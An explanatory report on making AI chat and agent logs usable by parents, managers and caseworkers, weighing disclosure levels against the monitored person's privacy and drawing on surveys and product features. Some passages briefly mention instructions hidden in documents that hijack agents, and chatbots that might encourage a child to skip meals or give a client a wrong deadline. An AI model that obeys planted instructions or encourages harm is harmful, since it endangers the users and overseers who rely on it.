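# Making Logs of AI Activity Usable by Parents, Managers and Other Non-Expert Overseers

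## What AI logs contain and who has to read them

Most AI products keep a log, which records the messages people sent, the AI system's replies, any actions it took, the times and the settings. Software engineers and security staff have traditionally read these logs, but people without technical training now depend on them too. These overseers are the parents, teachers, managers and caseworkers who are responsible for someone's use of an AI or for the work an AI does. The monitored person is the one whose exchanges with the AI appear in the log, such as a child, an employee or a client.

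Few overseers read a log directly. They usually see a short summary of a conversation or a period of activity, or they receive an alert when an event or pattern seems to need attention. A language model writes most of these summaries. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already sends some alerts to parents. An overseer needs enough information to act sensibly, and the monitored person has an interest in keeping the rest private.

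### Chatbot logs and agent logs

The log of a person talking with a chatbot is mainly a transcript, with each message and reply in order. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes the copy that a ChatGPT user can request. It is a compressed folder containing the conversations in JSON, a format meant for programs, and a viewer that opens in a web browser and can search the text. The export can take up to seven days. If the user requests it from the ChatGPT settings, the download link expires after 24 hours and works only for someone signed in to the same account, so a parent needs the child's cooperation or password. The export leaves out chats the user has already deleted, so a parent who finds nothing worrying in it may not have seen every conversation.

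An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as opening files, changing documents or sending messages, so its log has to cover those actions as well as the words. Microsoft publishes the format of the audit records for Copilot, its workplace assistant. Each record identifies the user, the time and the application. It lists every file, email or other item that the AI used to answer the request, whether the AI read, created or modified it, and whether the attempt succeeded. Other fields give the agent's name and version, the add-ons in use, and warnings of attacks, either by a user trying to get round the safety rules or through instructions hidden in a document that the AI opened.

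These records largely omit the conversation. In Microsoft's sample entry, a request and its answer appear as two thirteen-digit numbers, each with a true-or-false flag showing whether the user wrote it. For agents that a company builds with Copilot Studio, the audit log contains only an identifier for the transcript. A manager who opens the audit log alone can learn that an agent modified a certain file at a certain minute, but not what anyone had asked it to do. Microsoft offers a separate tool that can display the text of the conversation.

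### The overseers

The people who receive summaries and alerts differ in what they are responsible for, how much time they can spend reading and what they can do about a problem.

| Overseer | Responsible for | Time available | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | One child or a few, at all hours | A few minutes, around work and family life | Talk with the child, change settings, contact a doctor or the school |
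| School counsellor | The welfare of many students | Gaps between appointments, in school hours | See the student, call the family, refer to health or child-protection services |
| Manager | A team's work, including work done by agents | Part of a day full of other duties | Correct the work, restrict an agent's access, speak with the employee |
| Caseworker | A caseload of clients, under law and agency rules | Preparation before a visit or decision | Check facts with the client, correct the file, arrange a service, consult a supervisor |

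Someone who reads a log rarely knows both the user and the problem well. A parent can often tell whether a remark is out of character but may have no idea how serious it is. A counsellor is trained to judge this but may hardly know the student and does not work at night. The consequences of a misreading also depend on who makes it. A parent who misunderstands a joke can apologise, but a manager's mistake may go into an employee's personnel file, and a caseworker's may affect the help a family receives.

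Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 and showed them twelve simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Most parents wanted a real-time notification, such as a text message, when their child raised a sensitive or potentially concerning topic. Because the parents were responding to invented exchanges, their stated wishes may not predict how they would respond to the tenth notification in a month.

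### Young people's chatbot use and what parents know of it

Chatbot use is now ordinary among American children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot, rising from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 77% at ages 16 and 17. About a quarter (24%) use some form of AI every day. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a second Common Sense Media survey, in which 47% of teens used AI in their free time at least weekly. Those who had done so the day before the survey had spent about an hour on it. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) puts use of any AI at 56% among 8- to 17-year-olds, and 11% have used it as someone to talk to or as a friend.

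Estimates of how many young people bring personal troubles to a chatbot vary considerably with the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of US teens had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used one for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). In the Common Sense Media survey, 37% of AI users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with an AI, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. "Discussing feelings" is broader than "emotional support", and the sample of 12- to 21-year-olds includes young adults, who seek mental health advice from chatbots more often than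 younger teens do.

Much of this happens without an adult's knowledge. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. In a Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had said or shown them something that was not okay or not meant for their age. Only a third of them had told a trusted adult about the most recent occasion.

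Many parents don't know that their teen uses chatbots. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 64% of teens said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teen did and about three in ten were unsure. Roughly four in ten parents had never talked with their teen about chatbots. Similarly, Common Sense Media found that 44% of children said no parent had talked with them about using AI safely. Only 18% of parents in the Pew survey would be comfortable with their teen getting emotional support from a chatbot, which may give teens who do so a reason not to tell them.

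Many parents also have less experience with these products than their children do. In a survey that Common Sense Media (2026) released in March, more than two-thirds of young people used AI regularly, compared with less than half of parents.

### An invented example: Maya's week

Maya, an invented 14-year-old, has 18 conversations with a chatbot in one week. Fifteen are about homework, and two develop a fantasy story that includes a violent battle. In the other, at 23:40 on Thursday, Maya writes that she has skipped lunch for two weeks and asks the chatbot not to tell anyone. The chatbot suggests that she talk to an adult she trusts.

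Thursday's conversation deserves an adult's attention. Two weeks of missed lunches could be the start of an eating disorder, but they could also come from bullying in the canteen, a shortage of money or a stomach complaint, and the log doesn't show which. Maya's request for secrecy also matters, because she has an interest in deciding whom she confides in. If an adult carelessly reveals that they have read her words, she may be less likely to confide in anyone again.

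### Why the raw log is hard to use

Even with the complete transcript, Maya's parent must read or skim up to 17 other conversations to find Thursday's exchange. In a pilot for their study, Driscoll and colleagues found that parents needed three to five times as long to check a conversation of several turns as a single question and answer. Only four parents took part, and their task was to judge whether invented scenarios were realistic, so the ratio is a rough guide. If 300 students each used a chatbot as much as Maya does, a school counsellor would face 5,400 conversations a week, too many to read.

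*Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (Yu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 parents and seven teenagers in early 2024, before ChatGPT had parental controls. Some parents shared an account with their child or read through the chat history themselves. Parents generally assumed their children used AI for schoolwork or to experiment, while teenagers described turning to it as a friend or confidant. The sample was small, but it suggests that access to a chat history does not guarantee that a parent finds what matters in it.

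A transcript also leaves out circumstances that a reader needs to interpret it. In one scenario from the study by Driscoll and colleagues, a child asks whether they can climb on the roof to see the stars better, and parents could not tell from the question whether the child understood the danger. In Maya's log, the most alarming words of the week are in battle scenes that need no response. Her remark about lunch contains no violent or obscene words, but to interpret it her parent would need to know whether she eats normally at dinner, or whether a teacher has already noticed something, and the log doesn't include either. Shortened reports can also remove context that the log does contain. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that two alerts testers received from ChatGPT in 2026 named a topic but didn't give the time of the conversation. Without the time, a parent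 cannot connect the alert with what else happened that evening.

Technical entries make logs even harder for managers and caseworkers to read. Microsoft's sample record lists a single opened document with several long strings of letters and digits, a web address and the identifier of a sensitivity label. An agent that consults twenty documents produces twenty such groups. A manager who wants to know, for example, whether the agent changed a customer's contract without permission has to find one field among hundreds and know a rule about permissions that may not appear in the record.

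Serious events are also rare. In the Common Sense Media survey, most children who use AI do so for fun (89%) and for schoolwork (85%), and nearly half use it for schoolwork every week. Only 8% of chatbot users recalled a chatbot ever saying or showing them something unsuitable more than once. This measure is imperfect because it relies on children's own sense of what is unsuitable, and it would miss Maya's Thursday, when the worrying words were hers. Still, it is consistent with routine exchanges vastly outnumbering serious ones. People who search through long stretches of routine material for something rare tend to lose concentration, and they also see a great deal that is none of their business.

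### Terms for judging alerts and summaries

Summaries and alerts reduce how much overseers have to read, but both can go wrong. Suppose a system checks Maya's conversations for violence and for signs of trouble with eating. It sends three alerts, one for Thursday night and one for each of the two battle stories. The battle alerts are *false alarms*, alerts about something that needed no action. A system that checked only for explicit mentions of suicide would send nothing, and Thursday's conversation would be a *miss*, an event that needed action but produced no alert.

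Four proportions describe how such a system performs:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of events needing action that produce an alert. The three-alert system caught the only such event, so its sensitivity for the week is 100%.
- *Specificity* is the share of harmless events that produce no alert. Fifteen of the 17 harmless conversations passed without one, which gives 88%.
- *Precision* is the share of alerts that concern something needing action, here one in three, or 33%.
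- The *base rate* is how common the events needing action are among everything logged. In Maya's week it is one conversation in 18, or about 6%.

Vendors may quote sensitivity or specificity, but a parent experiences precision, which depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose Maya's week is followed by nine more with the same homework and the same kind of stories, but no other conversation like Thursday's. The system's sensitivity is still 100% and its specificity still 88%, but it has now sent 21 alerts, of which 20 were false alarms. Its precision has fallen from 33% to about 5% because the base rate has dropped to one conversation in 171. A real week contains too few events to measure any of these proportions reliably. Someone must also first decide which events needed action, and a parent and a counsellor may disagree about that.

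The *faithfulness* of a summary is the degree to which it states only what the log supports, without distorting it. "Maya has an eating disorder" is unfaithful because Maya reported only missed lunches and the log contains no diagnosis. "Maya chatted about homework, stories and school lunches" is true but also unfaithful, because it makes her disclosure of two weeks without lunch sound like small talk. A faithful summary would be "Maya said she had skipped lunch for two weeks and asked the chatbot not to tell anyone. The chatbot suggested talking to an adult she trusts."

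Even that version reveals something Maya had asked to keep secret from her parent. The *disclosure level* is how much of the log an overseer sees. At the low end, Maya's parent would see only how long she spent with the chatbot that week, and nothing about the lunches. At the high end, the parent would see the full transcript, including every line of the fantasy story.

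## Deciding how much of a conversation to show

How much of a conversation to show depends on what the overseer has to decide. A parent deciding whether a 14-year-old may keep her phone in the bedroom needs to know how late she uses it, and reading her messages would not help. To decide whether to talk with her about missed lunches, the parent needs to know that she has missed them. A designer, or a family choosing settings, can write down the decision and the facts that could change it, then pick the lowest disclosure level that includes those facts. The report can leave out facts that wouldn't change the decision, even if the overseer would find them interesting.

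The five levels produce very different reports of Maya's week. Suppose she spent 5 hours and 10 minutes with the chatbot, including nine minutes on Thursday night.

| Disclosure level | What Maya's parent receives | What the parent learns about Thursday | What the parent learns about the other 17 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | "44 minutes a day on average" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Topic labels | "School, Writing, Health" | Maya asked about something to do with health | Their general subjects |
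| Summary | "Maya used the chatbot for homework and a fantasy story. On Thursday night she said she had skipped lunch for two weeks and asked it not to tell anyone. It suggested talking to an adult she trusts." | The missed lunches, the request for secrecy and the reply | That they were about homework and a story |
| Flagged excerpt | Maya's message from 23:40 and the chatbot's reply, word for word | The same facts, in her own words | Nothing, unless the system also flags the battle scenes |
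| Full transcript | All 18 conversations | Everything | Everything |

The levels can't be strictly ranked by how much they reveal. A flagged excerpt contains Maya's exact words from Thursday, but it can reveal less than a weekly summary about what else she did.

### Time spent

An overseer needs only figures for time spent to set bedtimes and daily limits and to judge whether chatbot use is crowding out sleep. Those figures show little about what the monitored person thinks or feels, so they give the overseer almost no chance of noticing distress. Thursday's conversation raised Maya's daily average only from 43 to 44 minutes. A report that also gave the times of day would show activity shortly before midnight on a school night, so her parent would at least have a reason to ask how she was sleeping.

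Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, built its Parental Insights report mainly around this level. The feature launched in March 2025, after parents had sued the company at least twice. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes it at launch as a weekly email to parents with the teen's average daily time on the website and app, the characters the teen used most and the time spent with each. The email includes nothing that the teen or the characters wrote. The characters' names can still be revealing, since several hours with a "therapist" suggest something different from several hours with a cartoon hero.

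Parents get this report only if the teen turns it on. According to instructions from Character.AI's Safety Center, reproduced by the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, the teen enters a parent's email address in the settings and invites the parent to see the activity. To stop sharing, the teen has to send a request, which the parent must confirm. Parents therefore can't use the feature in secret, and a teen can't withdraw from it without the parent knowing.

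Teenagers can no longer have the conversations that the report originally covered. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teens could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the parental reports among the tools available after the change. The Safety Center still described the weekly email when ConductAtlas captured the page on 11 September 2026.

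The future of the weekly email report is now doubtful. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the platform's buyer and states that no accounts of under-18 users, or data associated with them, would go to the buyer. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. If the court approves those terms, the new owner would start with no under-18 accounts for the email to cover.

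### Topic labels

Topic labels can help an overseer decide what to talk about with the user, or notice that a teen who used a chatbot only for homework has begun asking it about relationships. But they rarely show whether anything is wrong.

Meta shows parents who supervise a teen's account on Instagram or Messenger topic labels for the teen's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, but not the messages or replies. As of mid-2026, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, the parent sees up to 10 topics the teen has asked about in the last seven days, and the teen can see the same topics. Meta sorts messages into 16 broad topics, such as Academics, Entertainment, Relationships, and Health and Well-being.

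If Maya had used Meta AI, her parent might see the topics School, Writing, and Health and Well-being. The last covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use, so a question about hay fever would get the same label as two weeks without lunch. Thursday's conversation might instead appear under Lifestyle, where Meta puts food and drink along with parties, fashion and animals. Meta's example of a Lifestyle question is a request for an easy after-school snack. Her parent would not learn from either label that Maya had stopped eating lunch.

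Labels can also worry parents needlessly. When a teen asks about one sub-topic, Meta displays every sub-topic under the same heading, so the parent of a teen who asked about hay fever also sees "substance use and recovery". Meta explains this in a note, but a parent who sees the list first could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Some labels cover matters that a teenager may reasonably want to keep private and that require no action from anyone. For example, Relationships includes self-identity, and Spirituality includes alternative faiths.

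Meta presents the list as a way to start a conversation, and it is better suited to that than to detecting trouble, for which Meta has separate crisis alerts. The company worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on questions that parents can ask. One is about what has been on the teen's mind regarding a listed topic, and the accompanying advice is to look at the topics together. Maya might then mention the lunches, or she might say she had been curious about vitamins. Her parent could not tell that the second answer was untrue, but would also not have read anything she wrote.

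### Summaries

Of the five levels, a summary is the lowest at which Maya's parent learns about the lunches. Two sentences about Thursday give her parent enough information to decide to talk with her, pay attention to what she eats at dinner and consider calling a doctor. A vaguer message, such as "Maya may be having a hard time", would keep her secret, but her parent might then spend the conversation asking about friends and exams.

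How much a summary covers affects privacy as much as its length does. A summary of all 18 conversations would reveal the fantasy story to Maya's parent, who has no decision to make about it, while a summary of Thursday alone would keep it private. When to send the summary is a separate choice. A weekly summary sent on Sunday evening would report the missed lunches almost three days late.

At this level the parent also has to trust whoever or whatever wrote the summary. If a language model changed "skipped lunch" to "stopped eating", the parent would have nothing to compare it with. This is one reason to let overseers read the original passage when a decision depends on it.

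### Flagged excerpts

A flagged excerpt reproduces the passage that led to an alert. It is most useful when the decision depends on exact wording, such as when an overseer must judge whether a threat was serious, a joke or part of a story. If Maya's parent received only the label "violence" for one of the battle scenes, they would have to guess what it meant. A few lines about a dragon and a besieged castle would quickly show them that the violence was part of a story.

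Showing an excerpt works only if it includes enough surrounding text. A line in which a character swears to kill everyone in the hall could look like a threat against Maya's school if the system left out the sentence about the castle. Each extra line makes a misreading less likely but exposes a little more of the conversation.

Bark, an American monitoring service for parents, scans children's messages and online accounts for signs of problems such as bullying or self-harm. When it finds any, it sends the parent an alert with the relevant passage, so the parent can respond to it without routinely reading everything else the child writes.

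An excerpt from a chatbot conversation should normally include both the child's message and the chatbot's reply. Of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed, 20 worried about the possible intentions behind a child's message, and 13 thought a reply had missed what the child really meant. The reply can also change what a parent does next. Maya's parent would act differently if the chatbot had suggested talking to an adult than if it had congratulated her on her willpower.

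An excerpt is also more intimate than a summary because it contains the child's own phrasing, perhaps written in a hurry late at night. If a parent repeats that phrasing, the child will know they have read it. Maya's exact words add little to the fact of the missed lunches, so a summary of Thursday would be a better first message. Her parent could open the excerpt if the summary seemed odd.

### Full transcripts

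Some decisions do need the complete record. Suppose Maya's parent suspected that the chatbot had encouraged her to skip meals. The evidence might be small changes in its replies over several weeks, none alarming enough to flag. A parent making a formal complaint to the company would also need the original sequence of messages, and a caseworker might need it to establish what a client was told before a deadline passed.

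Before chatbots had parental controls, a parent who wanted to check on a conversation had to read the chat history itself. The parents Yu and colleagues interviewed during that period knew that AI companies collected basic details such as names and locations, but they did not fully realize that their children might also share personal traumas, medical records, and private details of their social and sexual lives.

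A parent who opens a full transcript to look for one problem may therefore see private matters unrelated to it. Maya's parent would see every question she had been too embarrassed to ask in class and a story she may not have wanted anyone to read. If she had mentioned a friend's troubles, her parent would see those too, although the friend had no say in it.

A lower disclosure level limits what the overseer sees, but the company still holds the transcript. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to the planned sale of chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats covered subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the company had linked them to users' profiles, internet addresses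 and, for users it had flagged, risk scores. A parent who had received only the weekly email would have seen none of this. Character.AI later said that the buyer will receive no under-18 accounts or data, which answers part of the objection, but adults' chat histories will still go to the buyer with the platform if the court approves the sale.

Sending transcripts to overseers adds to this risk, because each transcript sent leaves another copy in an inbox or on a shared family computer. A system can reduce the risk by showing the overseer a passage for a limited time instead of emailing it.

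### Which levels parents want

Driscoll and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence of what parents would choose. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write exchanges between a child and a chatbot, then removed near-duplicates until 66 remained. Four parents rated each exchange for realism and for how much it would concern them. The researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic but concerned some parents more than others. In one, a child asks how to start a small fire in their room without getting caught. In others, a child wants to get only perfect scores at school, asks what happens if someone forgets to turn off the stove, or tells the chatbot "I love you".

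None of the 24 parents interviewed had rated the scenarios. Each looked at as many of the 12 scenarios as they could in up to 45 minutes, in random order. For each scenario that concerned them, they explained why, how they would change the reply, and whether and how they would want to know about the exchange.

Their answers varied along two dimensions. *Involvement* is when and how the parent takes part, which ranges from sitting beside the child to hearing only about exceptional events. *Content access* is how much of the conversation the parent can see. The researchers counted how many parents mentioned each combination at least once:

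| What parents wanted | Number of parents, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| An alert about flagged activity | 20 |
| The full transcript, to review afterwards | 13 |
| A summary, to review afterwards | 8 |
| To be present while the child uses the chatbot | 1 |
| To check in with the child during use | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 24 because parents could ask for more than one thing. Many saw transcripts and summaries as additions to alerts. One parent, responding to the child who says "I love you", wanted a weekly summary of certain topics but saw no need for an immediate notification.

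The 20 parents who wanted alerts were mainly saying when they wanted to hear from the system. An alert can contain a topic label, a two-sentence summary or a long excerpt, and we can't infer from the popularity of alerts which of these a parent should receive.

Parents' preferences depended more on the child's age and personality than on the content of the scenario. Parents of younger children more often wanted full transcripts, while parents of older children tended to prefer alerts about worrying messages. Individual parents mostly kept to the same few choices across scenarios. One said that a younger son would need a different degree of monitoring because his personality and interests were different. These findings favour a separate setting for each child over one setting for the whole family or a long list of settings for each topic.

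The numbers are not a reliable guide to what parents in general want, because the sample was small and the age pattern rests on groups of four to eight parents. The researchers also chose scenarios likely to divide opinion, and when a parent was not concerned at all, the interviewer moved on without asking what they would want to see. The results therefore cover troubling exchanges much better than the homework and entertainment that fill most logs. Preferences might have depended more on content if the scenarios had included a routine request, such as help with fractions.

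The format may also have made transcripts look more attractive than they would be in practice. Each scenario was one message and one reply, so a parent could read the "full transcript" in under a minute, whereas Maya's would run to 18 conversations. A transcript would also be most valuable for problems that develop gradually, such as a child coming to depend on a chatbot over several months, and single exchanges can't show these.

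The researchers interviewed no children, which is the study's most important limitation on questions of privacy. A few parents explicitly mentioned their child's privacy, and some expected to monitor in less detail as the child grew older. Others thought safety should come first. A 14-year-old might weigh privacy and safety very differently, and might stop confiding in the chatbot if she knew a parent could read everything. The study shows what some parents would ask for, but a system based only on their requests would leave out the views of the child, who has the most to lose from disclosure.

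### Moving between levels

An overseer can change how much they see over time. Driscoll and colleagues propose making privacy the default and requiring parents who want to see more to state a purpose and a time limit. An alert would first lead to a short check-in with the child. If that was not enough, the parent could temporarily see more, with the child's knowledge, and access would return to the minimum once the concern had passed. The researchers did not build or test such a system, but it fits the principle of showing only what a decision requires.

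For Maya, the routine report could show only how long she used the chatbot and at what hours. On Thursday night, the system would send her parent a two-sentence summary of that conversation. Her parent could talk with her the next day and might learn that other girls had been making comments in the canteen. If her account seemed to conflict with the summary, the parent could open the excerpt. Only a further concern, such as signs that the chatbot had encouraged her, would justify looking at earlier conversations, and then only those about food. The fantasy story would remain private throughout.

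This arrangement works only if the system detects Thursday's conversation. If it misses the remark about lunch, Maya's parent sees an ordinary week with one late night. Routinely showing more gives some protection, provided the parent reads it. This can be justified when a miss would be especially harmful, for example if Maya had recently recovered from an eating disorder. Her parent might then receive a brief summary of any conversation about food or weight, while homework and stories stayed out of the report.

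The right balance also depends on the child's age. An eight-year-old may not recognise a dangerous suggestion or know when to ask for help, and usually needs less privacy from parents. A 17-year-old may be using a chatbot to think through a relationship, or a health question they could lawfully take to a doctor alone. A setting chosen at eight would be a very poor fit by 17, so the system should ask the family to review it, perhaps once a year.

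The same method can lead to a different level for another overseer of the same child. A school counsellor deciding whether to see Maya on Friday needs to know the facts from Thursday and whether anyone at home is already aware of them. The counsellor does not decide Maya's bedtime, and so does not need even the time figures that suit her parent.

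## Agreeing terms with the monitored person

An overseer can choose a disclosure level alone, but the choice affects the monitored person. If Maya first learns about the reports when her parent brings up the lunches, she will probably feel spied on, even if the report was two sentences long. Settling the terms beforehand avoids that surprise and gives her a chance to object. But a parent can still overrule a 14-year-old, and an employee who needs the job can't easily refuse an employer. Because the agreement is never entirely free, the overseer should justify the monitoring as well as announce it.

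### The arguments for oversight and for privacy

A seven-year-old may take a chatbot's suggestion literally and can't recognise manipulation. Parents already supervise most of a young child's life, and few people would think it odd for them to supervise chatbot use too. But a young child also benefits from asking silly or embarrassing questions in private, and a stored record of those questions could outlast childhood. If someone at home is hurting the child, the chatbot may be the only place the child can mention it.

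Both arguments are stronger for a teenager. Eating disorders and self-harm often begin in adolescence, and shame keeps them hidden. A parent who finds out a month late may have lost the best chance to help. But teenagers also need practice making their own decisions, and some of their questions are very intimate. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reports that many young people turn to chatbots after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones. A teenager who expects a parent to read the question may not ask it, and then neither the chatbot nor the parent can help.

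An employer is responsible to customers for what its staff and AI agents do. If an agent changes a contract or deletes a file, the company needs a record of who instructed it, and that record can also clear an employee of blame. However, the same log may show that the employee asked about a pregnancy, a pay dispute or how to complain about the manager who reads it. An employer could also begin monitoring for security and later use the data to rank staff.

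If an AI system gives an adult client of a social agency the wrong deadline, the client may lose a benefit or a home. A caseworker who checks the log might catch the error in time, and might also find that the client mentioned a danger to a child. But a caseworker has no parental authority over an adult, who is entitled to make decisions the caseworker thinks unwise. Clients who fear that a remark will count against them may also hide facts the caseworker needs to help them.

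### Necessity and proportionality

Two tests, common in privacy and human-rights law, help to weigh these arguments. Monitoring is *necessary* if it serves a specific, legitimate aim that a less intrusive measure would not serve about as well. It is *proportionate* if the expected benefit justifies the harm to the monitored person and to anyone else in the log. Monitoring has to pass both tests. Reading every message might be the only way to find out whether a teenager ever swears at a chatbot, but finding out would not justify the intrusion.

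In Maya's week, the tests give a different answer for each of her parent's possible aims:

- *Getting her to sleep on time.* A report of the hours she spends with the chatbot would serve this aim, but so would charging her phone in the kitchen overnight, which involves no monitoring. The report is necessary only if the family has tried the kitchen or has a reason not to.
- *Protecting her health.* The chatbot has already suggested talking to an adult, and Maya may not do so. A topic label would tell her parent too little. The two-sentence summary of Thursday's conversation is therefore necessary, and it is proportionate because two weeks of missed lunches can harm a growing 14-year-old. Her request for secrecy is a reason to limit what the report includes and to tell her about it, but it doesn't outweigh the risk.
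- *Finding out whether the chatbot encouraged her.* This aim justifies opening the conversations about food, but no others.
- *General reassurance.* This aim is too vague to pass. Any amount of reading could serve it, and no result would tell the parent when to stop.

Small changes in the facts can change the result. If Maya had written that she skipped lunch once because the queue was too long, an alert would fail the proportionality test. The result also depends on whether monitoring works. An alert that rarely leads to useful help has little benefit to weigh against its drawbacks, and monitoring that makes Maya stop confiding in people may leave her less safe.

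### What research on families has found

In a 2000 study of 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that most of what parents knew about their child's friends, whereabouts and activities came from what the child chose to tell them. This voluntary disclosure was also more closely linked to less delinquency than what parents learned by asking questions or imposing rules. Researchers had reported for decades that teenagers whose parents monitored them closely got into less trouble. Stattin and Kerr pointed out that the usual questionnaires measured how much parents knew, and that researchers had assumed this knowledge came from surveillance.

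The link doesn't prove that confiding in parents prevents delinquency. A teenager who has been stealing has more to hide, so may say less at home. A warm relationship could also lead to both more openness and less delinquency.

Researchers who later followed high school students found support for part of the argument. Adolescents' disclosure predicted what parents knew, while parents' monitoring did not. But parental control directly reduced problem behaviour over time, and having fun together as a family was indirectly linked to less trouble, partly through disclosure. Other researchers warned against concluding that parents have little influence. Parents may affect whether a child confides in them, for example by how they react to bad news.

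The finding that surveillance yields little may not hold for automatic summaries, which can give parents knowledge that no child volunteered. The parents in the 2000 study couldn't receive a message quoting what a child had typed at 23:40. Monitoring still risks making children tell their parents less, and a log contains only what the child types into one product. If Maya stops talking to her parent, the parent also stops hearing from her about school, friends and the canteen.

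Children's reviews of parental-control apps are mostly harsh. Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018), in *Safety vs. Surveillance*, collected 29,272 reviews from the Google Play store and identified 736 written by children aged 8 to 19, covering 37 apps. Of these, 76% gave one star. Their average rating was 1.79 out of 5, against 3.66 for the remaining reviews, which the researchers presumed came from parents.

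Of the 581 low-rated reviews, 35% objected to excessive restrictions and 23% to invasions of privacy. Another 14% complained of bad parenting or a lack of communication, and several of these children asked why their parents didn't simply talk to them. One wrote that they and their father had "grown farther apart" since he installed the app. The 155 more favourable reviews often described a direct benefit to the child, such as help controlling phone use or a feeling of safety. Some children liked being able to negotiate, and one said they wouldn't be allowed a tablet without the app.

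People who post reviews tend to have strong opinions, so the 76% is not an estimate of how many monitored children object. The reviews are better evidence of why children object, though they date from 2012 to 2016 and many are about blocked websites and time limits rather than reports of conversations.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend that apps tell parents whom a teen communicates with and how often, without revealing the messages. This compromise works less well for chatbots. A parent can learn something from seeing that a teen often messages her biological father, but the other party in a chatbot log is always the chatbot, so a design that hides the messages can show only times or topics.

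Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018), in *A matter of control or safety?*, surveyed 215 parents and their teens aged 13 to 17 about monitoring apps and found that greater parental control was associated with more online risks. Control might push teens into hiding what they do, but parents might equally tighten control after something has gone wrong. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish these explanations, so it can't establish whether control makes children safer.

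*Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2023) reviewed 40 studies in full, drawn from an initial 1,656 articles, and found both beneficial and harmful outcomes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) note that earlier research links the *overuse* of restriction and surveillance to damage to the parent-child relationship and to children's sense of autonomy. These findings support limited monitoring that the child knows about, but they don't establish how much monitoring is too much.

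### What monitored students report

Schools were monitoring students on a large scale before parents began receiving chatbot summaries. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties nonprofit, surveys students, parents and teachers about software that tracks what students write, search for and display on their screens. For CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 348 high school students said their school used such monitoring. Of these, 48% agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas online because they might be monitored, down from 58% a year earlier. Among those with learning differences, the share was 60%. Of all 348 students, 78% said they were more careful about what they searched for.

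Students who search more carefully may be avoiding pornography in class or holding back from looking for help. Two-thirds of teachers in the survey thought monitored students were less likely to visit websites that might help them, such as pages on mental health or on coming out to their families.

Teachers also linked monitoring to discipline more often than to support. In the same survey, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said the software had flagged students for breaking disciplinary rules, while 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor, therapist or social worker. The referrals are a benefit if the students needed them. Among students, 66% were comfortable with monitoring to detect a possible mental health crisis, but only 22% were comfortable with monitoring to determine whether a student was LGBTQ+.

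In a larger survey in summer 2024, 1,129 students said that their school monitored online activity. According to CDT (2024), 45% of them reported that they or another student had got in trouble for something done online, and 29% that someone had got in trouble for how they reacted when confronted. A fifth reported contact from law enforcement. In addition, 12% said that they or another student had been "outed", meaning that someone had shared a student's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent. The figure had been 19% a year earlier. Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2025), in *Out of Step*, compare LGBTQ+ students with others:

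| Students at schools with monitoring, 2024 | LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with the monitoring | 38% | 60% |
| Got in trouble, or know a student who did | 55% | 41% |
| Were outed, or know a student who was | 18% | 10% |

CDT's *Hand in Hand*, based on surveys in summer 2025, reports that these harms remained common but were no more widespread than in the 2023–24 school year. It also found that 87% of students said their school monitored them, while only half of parents knew their child's school did so.

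The 12% is the share of students who reported that monitoring had outed "you or another student", not the share who were outed. If one outing becomes known throughout a school, hundreds of students can truthfully report it. LGBTQ+ students may also know more LGBTQ+ classmates, which would raise their figure even if each student faced the same risk. The surveys on self-censorship rely on students' own explanations of their behaviour and include no comparison with similar schools that don't monitor. They are good evidence that these harms occur, but not of how much monitoring adds to them.

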